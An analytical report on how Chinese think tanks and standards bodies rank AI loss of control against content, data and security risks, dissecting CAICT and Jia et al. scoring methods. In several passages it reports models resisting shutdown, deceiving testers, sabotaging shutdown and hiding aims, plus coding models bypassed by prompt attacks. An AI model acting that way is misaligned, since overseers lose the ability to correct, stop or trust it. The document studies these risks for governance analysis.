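# How Chinese AI risk reports rank loss of control against content, data and national security risks

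## Which reports are being compared, and how can a ranking be read from them?

Chinese think tanks, universities and expert committees write AI risk reports that collect evidence on what can go wrong with AI and sort it into types. The risks covered include chatbots that give politically forbidden answers, leaked training data, AI-assisted hacking and loss of control (失控, *shikong*), when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A related risk is misalignment, when a system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.

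Researchers and officials abroad read the reports to gauge how worried China's experts are about loss of control and misalignment. This is hard to judge because most reports list risks without ranking them, and the Chinese words for "safety" and "loss of control" each cover several worries. The writers also work under an official formula, "balancing development and security", which means that growth and protection from threats must advance together. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest version of the main official risk document, makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" in the same paragraph as its commitment to preventing risks.

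### Who writes the reports, and for whom

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI products since 2018 and manages an alliance of AI companies and academic institutions, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes. Its readers are therefore both the ministry and the firms whose models it tests. Other government bodies sometimes help write its reports. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese texts on AI, lists the employers of one report's four authors as CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which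 runs the police.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places TC260 and CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response centre, under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 and CNCERT issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Version 3.0 followed a year later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the regulator as drafters of version 3.0, but not CNCERT. The list is open-ended, so CNCERT may still have taken part. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think its main readers are domestic standards bodies, ministries and AI developers, even though each version has an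 official English translation.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has two relevant institutes. The Center for International Security and Strategy, or Tsinghua CISS, describes its work as serving "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". The notice for its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) lists policy suggestions for decision-makers as one of the report's two objectives. A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee directs the center's management committee. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works more narrowly on AI policy and dialogue with foreign experts. Its head, Xue Lan, and its honorary chair, the former diplomat Fu Ying, have good connections to Chinese policymakers and have both spoken of extreme risks from AI. Tsinghua CISS lists Xiao Qian as both its own deputy director and vice dean of I-AIIG.

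Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) opened in July 2025 with support from the Shanghai city government. It addresses partners abroad, particularly in the Global South, and wants to narrow the gap in AI capability between countries. Its *Advancing Global AI Innovative Governance Research in the Intelligent Age* also sets the centre the task of advancing "a Chinese approach to AI governance".

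The Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*, publishes academic syntheses of AI risk. Academy projects on regulating large models funded both articles relevant here, so the articles were probably written partly for regulators.

Unlike the other publishers compared here, Concordia AI has no ministry or university above it. It calls itself a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It writes largely for an international audience, through an English newsletter, a recurring survey of AI safety in China and its own monitoring of risks from leading models. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main international synthesis. Many foreign readers know Chinese documents only through Concordia AI's summaries, which focus on the passages about frontier risk, meaning possible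 large-scale harm from the most capable models. Loss of control can therefore seem more prominent in a summary of a CAICT or TC260 report than it is in the full text.

All the other bodies belong to the party-state or depend on it. If they rank risks similarly, that may reflect shared official language as much as separate judgements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Their disagreements are more informative, because an industry ministry, an internet regulator and a foreign-policy centre have different interests to protect.

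### Why an "AI safety report" may be about censorship

Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from attack or political threat), so translators have to choose between them, and their choices differ. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) rendered the title of a Chinese think tank's *anquan* white paper as "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper", although the paper's explanation of the word begins with Asimov's three laws of robotics. TC260 has "Cybersecurity" in its English name but used "Safety" in the title of its framework. Ding, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, writes "safety/security".

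China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a national standard on AI *anquan* under which developers must guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, among them "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Most of this is content security, which means preventing AI output that is illegal, politically forbidden or contrary to official values. Although the standard's English title uses the word "safety", it contains little about systems that resist their operators.

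Other *anquan* documents are about hacking. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source models that write code, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Still others are about error and over-reliance. *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Li, Qi and Fang, assesses how faithful a model's output is, how much people depend on the technology and how well the authorities can govern it. Its worked example is software that helps doctors make clinical decisions.

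A single document often covers several of these subjects. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded laboratory, runs a test platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that one of its tests checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and another checks whether the model produces material useful for a cyberattack. A single safety score from such a platform combines both kinds of result.

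Counting Chinese documents with "AI safety" in the title therefore does not measure concern about loss of control. Searching for "controllable" (可控), a word that appears throughout Chinese AI policy, does not measure it either. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

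### What counts as loss of control

The most careful Chinese attempt to define loss of control is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, director of the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term in the context of AI. Writers instead define control and call whatever falls short of it *shikong* (loss of control).

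Li then separates two dimensions of loss of control. In one, the thing itself (a person or a machine) stops working according to set rules or human will. In the other, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either can happen without the other. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn has departed from its rules, but its owner can still switch it off. A trading system might follow its instructions exactly and run too fast for anyone to intervene. Li proposes that loss of control occurs when an AI system fails to operate in accordance with the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. Under the first condition, misalignment alone counts as loss of control and, if the condition is read literally, so does an ordinary malfunction.

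Li also borrows two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to paying for and equipping it. "Effective control" is a stricter test, which requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggests putting "the AI system" in place of the armed group. The choice of test would matter a great deal for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. An agent that picks its own steps towards a goal set by its user could routinely be under the user's overall control but not their effective control.

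The glossary's examples, which Li takes partly from version 2.0 of TC260's framework, show how far the readings diverge. On a narrow reading, loss of control is what TC260 describes under the heading of AI "self-awareness": a sudden leap in intelligence after which an AI system acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. A broad reading also includes what TC260 calls loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that scenario, an AI system answers terrorists' requests for help without disobeying anyone, and the existing system of arms control fails. Western authors would normally classify this as misuse. A reader who searches the framework for *shikong* and counts the weapons passage will therefore find more evidence of concern about runaway AI than one who keeps to the narrow reading.

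Version 3.0 covers the same range of meanings. TC260 uses *shikong* for misbehaving agents and for a single robot that goes wrong within a group, and it separately discusses AI that escapes human control altogether. Only the narrow reading allows comparison with Western syntheses, because Western debate, as Arcesati notes, centres on existential risk from superintelligence. The broad reading is still useful because Chinese authors who want an off-switch for agents are working on part of the same problem, even if they never mention superintelligence.

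### Reading weight where nobody states a ranking

Few of the reports rank risks by importance. Sheehan and Singer find nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework and leave open how the Party would rank them. The framework does have a five-level scale, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it rates risk by where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The scale helps a regulator distinguish a risky deployment from a harmless one, but it does not rank data leaks, for example, above or below loss of control.

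The reports may also lack explicit rankings because AI risks are hard to measure. In the CISS essay *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?"), Dong argues that AI has no equivalent of climate science's measurable indicators. Nobody can prove that mass unemployment is a greater danger than a superintelligent takeover, or the reverse, so in Dong's view assessing AI risk becomes "strategic gamesmanship" between countries.

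When a report doesn't publish a ranking, readers have to infer how much weight it gives a risk from indirect signs: whether the risk appears in the taxonomy, where it is listed, how much space it gets, whether anyone tests for it, and whether a concrete countermeasure follows. When these signs conflict, the ones that take more effort deserve more trust. Adding a line to a taxonomy takes almost no effort, whereas a test takes engineers and computing time, and a countermeasure commits somebody to building something.

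When a report gives a risk a **stated priority level**, that is the most direct evidence of its ranking, but the level depends entirely on the formula behind it. According to Concordia AI, the priority scale in CAICT's November 2025 report combines severity, likelihood and technological maturity, so a catastrophic but distant risk can rank below a chatbot's data leaks. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues in the engineering academy's journal, sorts the risks of large language models into high, medium and low. It starts from real incidents and scores them with a modified version of DREAD, a software security method whose initials stand for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of these criteria concern how easily someone could find a flaw, exploit it and do so again.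 Loss of control in the narrow sense needs no attacker and has few past incidents to score, so this kind of method will probably underrate it.

A risk's presence in a taxonomy shows only that the authors knew of it and thought it respectable enough to print, which is a low bar when there are thirty entries to fill. Absence is just as hard to interpret. Concordia AI was surprised to find nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in CAICT's 2025 report, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. TC260's February 2024 guidance on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not mention them. The drafters may have cared less by then, or they may have thought that a more authoritative standard should contain only what an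 inspector can check.

**Position in a list** often reflects the technical life cycle rather than importance. TC260 starts with inherent risks, which arise from the model or system itself, then covers risks in application, and ends with derivative risks, which spread into society through use. AI that escapes human control belongs to the last group, so it comes near the end. But in an appendix to version 2.0 on principles for trustworthy AI, TC260 puts human control at the top. A reader who relied on position alone could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same document. Order is a better guide to priority where no technical sequence explains it, as with the socialist values that open the list of 31 risks. The same may be true of leaders' speeches. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum, recalls that safety used to come at the end of such speeches and treats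 its more prominent place in 2026 as a signal.

The **space** a report gives a risk depends partly on how much material was available. CAICT had results for 15 coding models across three types of task, which gave it more to write about than a hypothetical takeover would. Space also depends on the commission. A committee asked to write about agents will spend most of its pages on their everyday problems. The account of a TC260 study on agents in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* fits that pattern, as it deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures.

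A test is good evidence that an institution takes a risk seriously, but published tests are an incomplete record. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included two items that bear on loss of control, one on hostility to humanity and one that translators render as either "appeals for rights" or "appeal for power". A year later CAICT's quarterly update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, and Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk. He later withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. Law and commerce also distort the record. A company must satisfy the internet regulator's content rules before it can launch a model in China, and it can show a good CAICT score to customers, so a large number of content tests reflects firms' legal and commercial needs as much as experts' fears.

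**Vague countermeasures** suggest that a risk is listed only for completeness. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 proposed only that the assessment of flaws that spread from open-source models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. For loss of control, it named circuit breakers and one-click control for use in extreme situations. These are more specific, but the framework routinely pairs risks with countermeasures, and naming a mechanism doesn't mean that it works yet. One measure can also serve several purposes. The agent study includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes to suggest some concern about loss of human control, but the same limits would also address data security risks, such as an agent emailing a customer database to the wrong address.

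## Where does loss of control stand when Chinese authors rank risks explicitly?

Two Chinese publications grade AI risks by a stated method, and neither places loss of control near the top. In November 2025 CAICT gave medium-low priority to loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks). It ranked data leaks from chatbots higher. In 2026 Jia and colleagues graded the risks of large language models as high, medium or low, but excluded catastrophic risks from the grading.

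Loss of control ranks low because of how each method handles likelihood. Both methods work much better for risks that have already caused harm than for those that haven't. The low ranking doesn't mean that the authors expect loss of control to be mild, and CAICT scored its severity as very high.

### How CAICT arrives at "medium-low"

The details of CAICT's ranking come from Concordia AI's English summary of the November report. The summary gives no weights for severity, likelihood and technological maturity and no formula for combining them, so an outsider can't recompute the ranking. It gives reasons for three of the levels.

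| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already present in current systems | None |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control |

The lowest level could include AI uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, risks that have not yet threatened the physical world, and risks that threaten only a small part of cyberspace.

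A modest harm can rank above a potentially enormous one if it is highly likely and the technology behind it is mature. The summary gives no example at the top of the ranking, so readers can't tell from it which risks CAICT wants the authorities to deal with first.

The medium-low rating also applies only to AI that develops self-awareness, one of two frontier risks that CAICT identifies at the level of the model. CAICT's evidence for this risk is a case in which AI agents talked to each other in a non-human language. This evidence is weak, since programs can exchange messages in an efficient code without being aware of anything. The other risk is "alignment resistance", which presumably means that a model resists attempts to shape its behaviour. This is closer to a problem that developers could meet in existing systems, but Concordia AI reports no priority level for it. CAICT may well take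 such nearer forms of loss of control more seriously than self-awareness.

For the distant version of loss of control, CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance. This is more than a token mention, but it doesn't commit anyone to specific work.

### Does low maturity count twice?

CAICT's variables for likelihood and technological maturity overlap. Loss of control of an AGI was unlikely in the near term partly because AGI did not exist when CAICT made the assessment. If CAICT lowers the likelihood for that reason and then lowers the priority again because the technology is immature, it counts the same fact twice.

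To see how much this could matter, suppose experts see a 20% chance that AGI arrives within the period they are considering, and a 30% chance that people lose control of it if it does. The likelihood of losing control is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the experts multiply by 0.2 again because the technology is immature, the figure falls to 1.2%. The figure for data leaks would stay the same, because chatbots already exist and their maturity is therefore 1. CAICT may not multiply its variables, but any method in which low likelihood and low maturity both lower a risk's priority has the same problem to some degree.

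Using maturity as a separate variable is defensible. CAICT designed its scheme to set priorities for governance measures, and maturity may indicate how much a regulator can usefully do today. An inspector can check whether a bank's chatbot exposes customer records but can't examine an AGI that nobody has built. On this reading, "medium-low" describes the risk's place in the order of work rather than the size of the danger, so CAICT can call the harm very severe without contradicting itself.

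This defence works less well for measures that take years to develop. If a reliable way to stop an advanced system needs a decade of research, that research should start while the technology is immature. CAICT's call for technical preparation suggests that it accepts part of this argument, but its variables don't include lead time, or reversibility unless CAICT counts that under severity. After a data leak, a company can fix the flaw and warn its customers, but people who have permanently lost control of a system by definition can't regain it.

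Double counting would also make the ranking unstable. In the example above, if the chance that AGI arrives rises from 20% to 80%, the likelihood of losing control rises fourfold, from 6% to 24%. The score that counts maturity twice rises sixteenfold, from 1.2% to 19.2%. A risk could rank near the bottom for years and then move up quickly, when there is least time to prepare. The medium-low rating dates from November 2025 and depends on a judgement about AI progress that needs regular revision. The summary gives no length for CAICT's "near term".

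The likelihood scores are probably rough. In another report two months later, CAICT acknowledged that the probability of some events, such as the use of AI in biochemical weapons, is hard to calculate. If so, any estimate of the likelihood of losing control of an AGI is at best an informed guess.

### What CAICT chose to test

CAICT's largest set of results in the November report covers AI models that write code. It first released these ratings in July 2025. According to ChinAI, the 15 models were all Chinese: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It anonymised most of the results, so customers can't easily use them to choose a safer model.

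The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as malware written on request. They had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. Writing from a description produced the worst results. Concordia AI reports that 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes, and that models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks (wording meant to bypass safeguards). When testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT considered explaining code less open to misuse, although the models made errors there too.

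CAICT's test set for coding models has more than 15,000 items, built partly from real open-source projects. It covers nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. Nothing in the summaries of the November report suggests a comparable effort on loss of control.

CAICT's coding tests measured whether a model would help a malicious person. They did not cover loss of control, since they didn't test whether the model would accept correction or allow someone to switch it off. CAICT does warn that coding models could make cyberattacks autonomous and "unmanned", which is closer to the risk of systems acting without human direction.

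The testing effort does not independently confirm the priority levels, because a mature technology attracts both a higher priority and more tests. CAICT can, for example, download an open-source coding model and attack it in an afternoon. Developers also have commercial reasons to take part. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, with tests planned for June and July and certificates to follow. The tests Jeffrey Ding highlights in ChinAI include the security of AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of development platforms and an "AI coding autonomy rate". Judging by their names, none of them examines whether a system resists human control, although the autonomy test could produce relevant data if it measures how long a system can work alone.

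### The January 2026 report for industry

In January 2026 CAICT published another report with a very similar title, *人工智能安全治理研究报告(2025年)* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"). It contains no priority levels. It is a guide to managing AI risks in companies, and its acknowledgements include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, two mobile operators, a bank and a coal research institute.

CAICT opens this guide by claiming that attention worldwide has moved from broad risks to the concrete safety risks of industrial development, with more emphasis on realizing the benefits of AI and removing the risks that hold back its adoption. The developments it describes include France calling its 2025 international meeting an "action summit" instead of a safety summit, and Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same year.

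The evidence for such a shift is mixed, even within CAICT's own survey. The same chapter covers a July 2025 statement by Chinese and Western scientists calling for red lines on AI behaviour, and a New York law on the most advanced models. CAICT's focus on industry also predates the change it describes. In December 2024 it published *人工智能风险治理报告(2024年)* ("AI Risk Governance Report"), whose subtitle already referred to a safety plan "for industry". But the 2024 report also described the world's understanding of AI risk as becoming more forward-looking, whereas by January 2026 CAICT was stressing practical obstacles to adoption.

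The newer report still covers loss of control. CAICT cites foreign tests in which leading models resisted shutdown or deceived their testers. It discusses them under emergent abilities, which appear as models grow and which developers can neither predict nor precisely limit. CAICT also lists failures of value alignment, and even technical loss of control, among the systemic problems that fixed defences cannot handle. Ding, reading the report for ChinAI, had found alignment failures among the "unknown risks" of fast-developing models.

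CAICT's framework mostly addresses problems other than loss of control. It combines management and technical measures across the development, deployment and use of AI. CAICT recommends that developers clean their training data and test for false statements, that deployers patch servers and filter harmful requests, and that service operators control access and label AI-generated content. A company that followed all of this would have fewer leaks and fewer false or harmful answers, but it would not necessarily know whether its model would stop when told to.

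In one paragraph, CAICT suggests three methods for dealing with models that comply on the surface while breaking the rules in substance: misleading a model about whether it is being tested, setting bait tasks that reveal hidden abilities, and monitoring the model's written reasoning. All three come from foreign laboratories and researchers. CAICT says companies should "carry out" attack simulations and "implement" tests for false statements, but "explore" tests of autonomy. The difference in wording may mean that CAICT takes the risk from autonomy seriously but does not yet expect ordinary companies to manage it.

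The chapter on individual industries includes some measures that limit what AI can do alone. Financial firms have proposed four levels of autonomy for AI applications, and CAICT describes a mine-scheduling system whose decisions must pass a second check against expert safety rules. These are everyday forms of human control. The mining check is meant to stop a wrong instruction from causing an accident underground, which could happen without the AI having aims of its own.

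CAICT's outlook explicitly orders its topics by time. For the short and medium term, it discusses the origin of AI-generated content, explainable decisions, company management systems and safety tests for particular industries. It then turns to a distant future in which AI might exceed human intelligence or become self-aware. CAICT considers it uncertain whether such a system's behaviour would remain consistent with humanity's core interests, and says the resulting risks deserve close attention. This agrees with the November rating, which combined very high severity with a low near-term likelihood.

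The division between the near and distant future is better evidence of CAICT's general view than the number of pages on each risk, because CAICT could have put the tests on shutdown and deception in the near term, given that they used models that already existed.

### Scoring 523 past incidents

Jia and colleagues, including the network security specialist Fang Binxing, selected 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024 from research papers, technical reports and a public database of AI incidents. The United States accounts for 210 cases, China for 143, the European Union for 93 and the rest of the world for 77, so any bias in the collection does not simply reflect Chinese experience.

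Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, first filled in a standard card for each case, recording details such as its cause, trigger and harm. Software then compared the models' answers, and three human specialists reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. In a trial with 100 cases, this procedure raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, from 0.74 for people alone to 0.89. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because if all six models misread a case in the same way, no human would review the card.

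The cases then fell into two groups of similar size. In 255 of them, the model caused the problem without any malicious outsider, and in the other 268 somebody deliberately set it off. Jia and colleagues divided these groups into nine categories and 28 types. The categories without an attacker are:

- hallucination
- bias and discrimination
- unclear limits of a model's abilities
- exposure of private or sensitive information

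The categories with an attacker are:

- tampering with training
- adversarial inputs, which are specially constructed to confuse a model
- manipulation through prompts
- abuse of a service
- theft of information

None of the nine categories is loss of control. The category on the limits of a model's abilities mainly concerns models that speak confidently about things they don't know, though it may sound related. The recommendations include "value alignment", but the detailed advice under that heading concerns bias. The authors knew of more extreme scenarios, because they cite a work on existential risk by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika and a taxonomy of dangerous AI by Roman Yampolskiy. But they formed their categories by grouping similar cases, so a risk with no cases couldn't become a category.

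Three other experts checked the categories by applying them to seven real AI applications. The categories covered more than 85% of the risks. This is a good sign for a regulator who wants to sort complaints about existing products, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete for future systems.

To grade a risk, Jia and colleagues give it a score from 1 to 9 on each of the five DREAD criteria. They combine the scores with two formulas:

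Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

Experts set the weights by judging which criterion in each pair mattered more. A matrix then combines the two results into a grade of high, medium or low.

Jia and colleagues demonstrate the method on a study in which researchers asked a search engine's AI chatbot ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues gave damage a 9 because lives were at stake, and affected users a 9 because people all over the world use search engines for health questions. They gave reproducibility a 7 because the errors followed a stable pattern, exploitability an 8 because any patient could trigger the problem with an ordinary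 question, and discoverability a 6.

The impact is therefore 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9, which counts as severe. The probability is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, which counts as frequent. Together, these two ratings make the risk high.

Wrong advice about medicines is a persuasive example of a widespread danger that deserves quick action. But its impact score is already 9, the maximum, so a disaster that killed millions of people could not score higher.

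### Why catastrophic risks fall outside the matrix

Jia and colleagues recognise this limit. They define 9 as the worst outcome that language models can cause within a foreseeable and manageable range. They write that catastrophic risks have extremely low probability, extremely high impact, complex causes and deep uncertainty. Such risks usually involve systems besides the model, so specialists should assess them separately for each setting, a task beyond ordinary regulation.

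Leaving these risks ungraded is more honest than forcing a number on them. Grading AI takeover as "low" because it had never happened would encourage officials to ignore it, while a grade of "high" would have no basis in the 523 cases. However, the paper's recommendations depend on the grades. For example, it recommends strong privacy techniques for high-risk uses of health records and standard compliance measures for medium-risk ones. A risk with no grade triggers none of these measures. According to the paper, experts can extend the framework if catastrophic risks appear later in AI development, but it doesn't specify who should do so or what sign should prompt it.

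They stop at three ordinary grades on the grounds that language models still operate in controlled settings, where their behaviour is predictable. That is doubtful, since CAICT wrote in January 2026 that nobody could predict which abilities a model would develop and that the limits of large models' abilities were unclear. The incident collection also ends in December 2024, so it can't reflect what AI agents have done since.

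The risk of loss of control in the narrow sense would be hard to assess even with a larger and newer collection of incidents. An incident database records harms that have occurred, not how many systems could have escaped control or how close any of them came. The absence of such a case among 523 incidents is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a considerable danger. If the loss of control were permanent, the first recorded case would also come too late to be useful.

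Applying the formulas to such an event shows the difficulty. The first row of the table below is the drug case from the paper, and the other two are hypothetical examples that are not in the paper.

| Case | Damage | Users | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Discoverability | Impact | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug information, as scored by Jia and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
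| Hypothetical loss of control with no precedent | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1.6 |
| The same event, if ordinary requests could trigger it and tests had repeated its early signs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

In the second row, damage and the number of affected users both get the highest score, so the impact is 9. Nobody has reproduced the event, no attacker knows how to cause it and nobody knows where to look for it, which gives a probability of 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. The paper rates privacy leaks, which are also damaging and hard to trigger reliably, at least medium because of their high impact. If the same rule applied here, loss of control would be rated medium or above, slightly higher than in CAICT's ranking. However, the paper sets catastrophic risks aside and so does not rate it.

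The third row scores the same disaster under different assumptions. In the drug case, exploitability meant how easily an ordinary user could trigger the problem, even by accident. If an everyday instruction to an AI agent could start a chain of events ending in loss of control, an exploitability score of 8 would be as justified as it was for the chatbot. Laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown could also raise the reproducibility score. The probability then rises from 1.6 to 6, while the harm stays the same. Assessors who disagreed about these assumptions could therefore apply the formula correctly and get very different results.

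Including laboratory tests would not require a new rule, because the drug study was already an experiment. Researchers asked the questions, and experts estimated what might happen to a patient who followed the answers. If that qualifies as a safety incident, a test in which a model sabotages its own shutdown could qualify too. The lack of loss-of-control cases therefore depends partly on what the authors chose to collect, not only on what has happened.

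The formula would also give a misaligned model a lower score for hiding its aims from its developers, even though being hard to detect makes it more dangerous. It assigns a lower probability to flaws that are hard to find, and a fall in discoverability from 9 to 1 takes 1.6 points off. This makes sense when the danger comes from hackers, who can't use a flaw they haven't found. When discussing particular risks, Jia and colleagues seem to recognize that hidden problems can be worse, since they treat undetected bias and unnoticed theft of information as more serious, but their formula can't account for this.

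The score also depends on the definition of loss of control. If ordinary malfunctions count, as they can under the Tsinghua CISS glossary's definition, many of the 523 incidents might qualify, and loss of control would be a high-probability risk with mostly modest damage. Under the narrow definition, perhaps none would qualify, and a single score would be useless because it would cover both frequent minor failures and an unprecedented disaster.

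### Ranking without a record of incidents

Chinese researchers have also proposed scales that, unlike an incident score, can be applied before anything has gone wrong. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues, appeared in the same engineering journal five years before the study of 523 incidents. It proposes assessing an AGI by its capability, motives and behaviour. But the scale only covers AGI systems, so a ministry couldn't use it to decide whether to deal first with a power-seeking AGI or a chatbot that leaks data.

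Qi Haotian (2025), an international relations scholar at Peking University, compares a wider range of risks in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"). Qi classifies them by how high they are and how easily people can identify them. High risks often involve military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, where losses can be large and direct. Commercial and social services generally carry lower risks. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, while complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are hard to identify. Unlike a single score, this classification allows a risk to rank high even if it is hard to identify. Loss of control isn't among Qi's main examples of high risk, although it could happen in a military system or a power grid.

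*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) uses a more unusual scale, drawn from computer science. It sorts safety problems by whether anyone can prove a system safe or discover that it is unsafe. At the first level, R1, engineers can prove safety before they release the system. At R2, they can only find out afterwards that it was unsafe. For example, if a program must never delete a certain file, engineers will know it is unsafe once it deletes the file, but they can't show that it never will just by waiting. At R3, they aren't guaranteed to discover the danger even after the fact.

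The paper places current AI below R3, the worst level. By CAICT's reasoning, that would be a reason to give loss of control a lower priority. The paper recommends otherwise because the lack of advance proof of safety is already a problem at R2. It calls for shifting from proving systems safe beforehand to controlling them while they run, through isolation, limited permissions and human intervention, with a "civilisation-level" kill switch at the centre.

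## How much weight do ideological content and data security receive?

Before a company can legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model for forbidden content, including political content, and reach a pass mark. The national standard for that test has no item on loss of control. Data security has its own laws, and the pre-launch checks also cover part of it.

A compulsory test gives a risk higher priority than a rating in a report does, because a failed content test can delay a product, while CAICT's medium-low rating for loss of control does not require anyone to act. But regulators can only require tests that fall within their legal powers and that an inspector can check. The tests are therefore better evidence of official priorities than of which risks Chinese experts consider most serious.

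### What a chatbot has to pass

In 2023 seven government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) then set out how companies should assess their services before filing them with the authorities. The current text is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It builds on TC260's document and took effect on 1 November 2025.

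This is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process. China Media Project notes that a company must file a model with the internet regulator before launching it. By the end of August 2025, companies had filed 538 generative AI services and registered another 263 applications or functions, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025) ("Report on the Development of Generative AI Applications").

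The assessment starts with the training data. A company samples each source and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means containing one of 29 listed risks. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks a larger sample, of which at least 98% must be clean.

Next, the company tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks (the same 29, plus inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services). People review the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software does the same for at least 1,000. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

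Two smaller banks, with at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses at the right times. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from one bank and no more than 5% of those sampled from the other. The second bank must include questions about China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so to pass, the model has to discuss these subjects within the content rules rather than avoid politics altogether.

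The risks fall into five groups. The table gives the minimum number of test questions and filter keywords that the standard requires for each group.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | None |
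| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 | None |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | None |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

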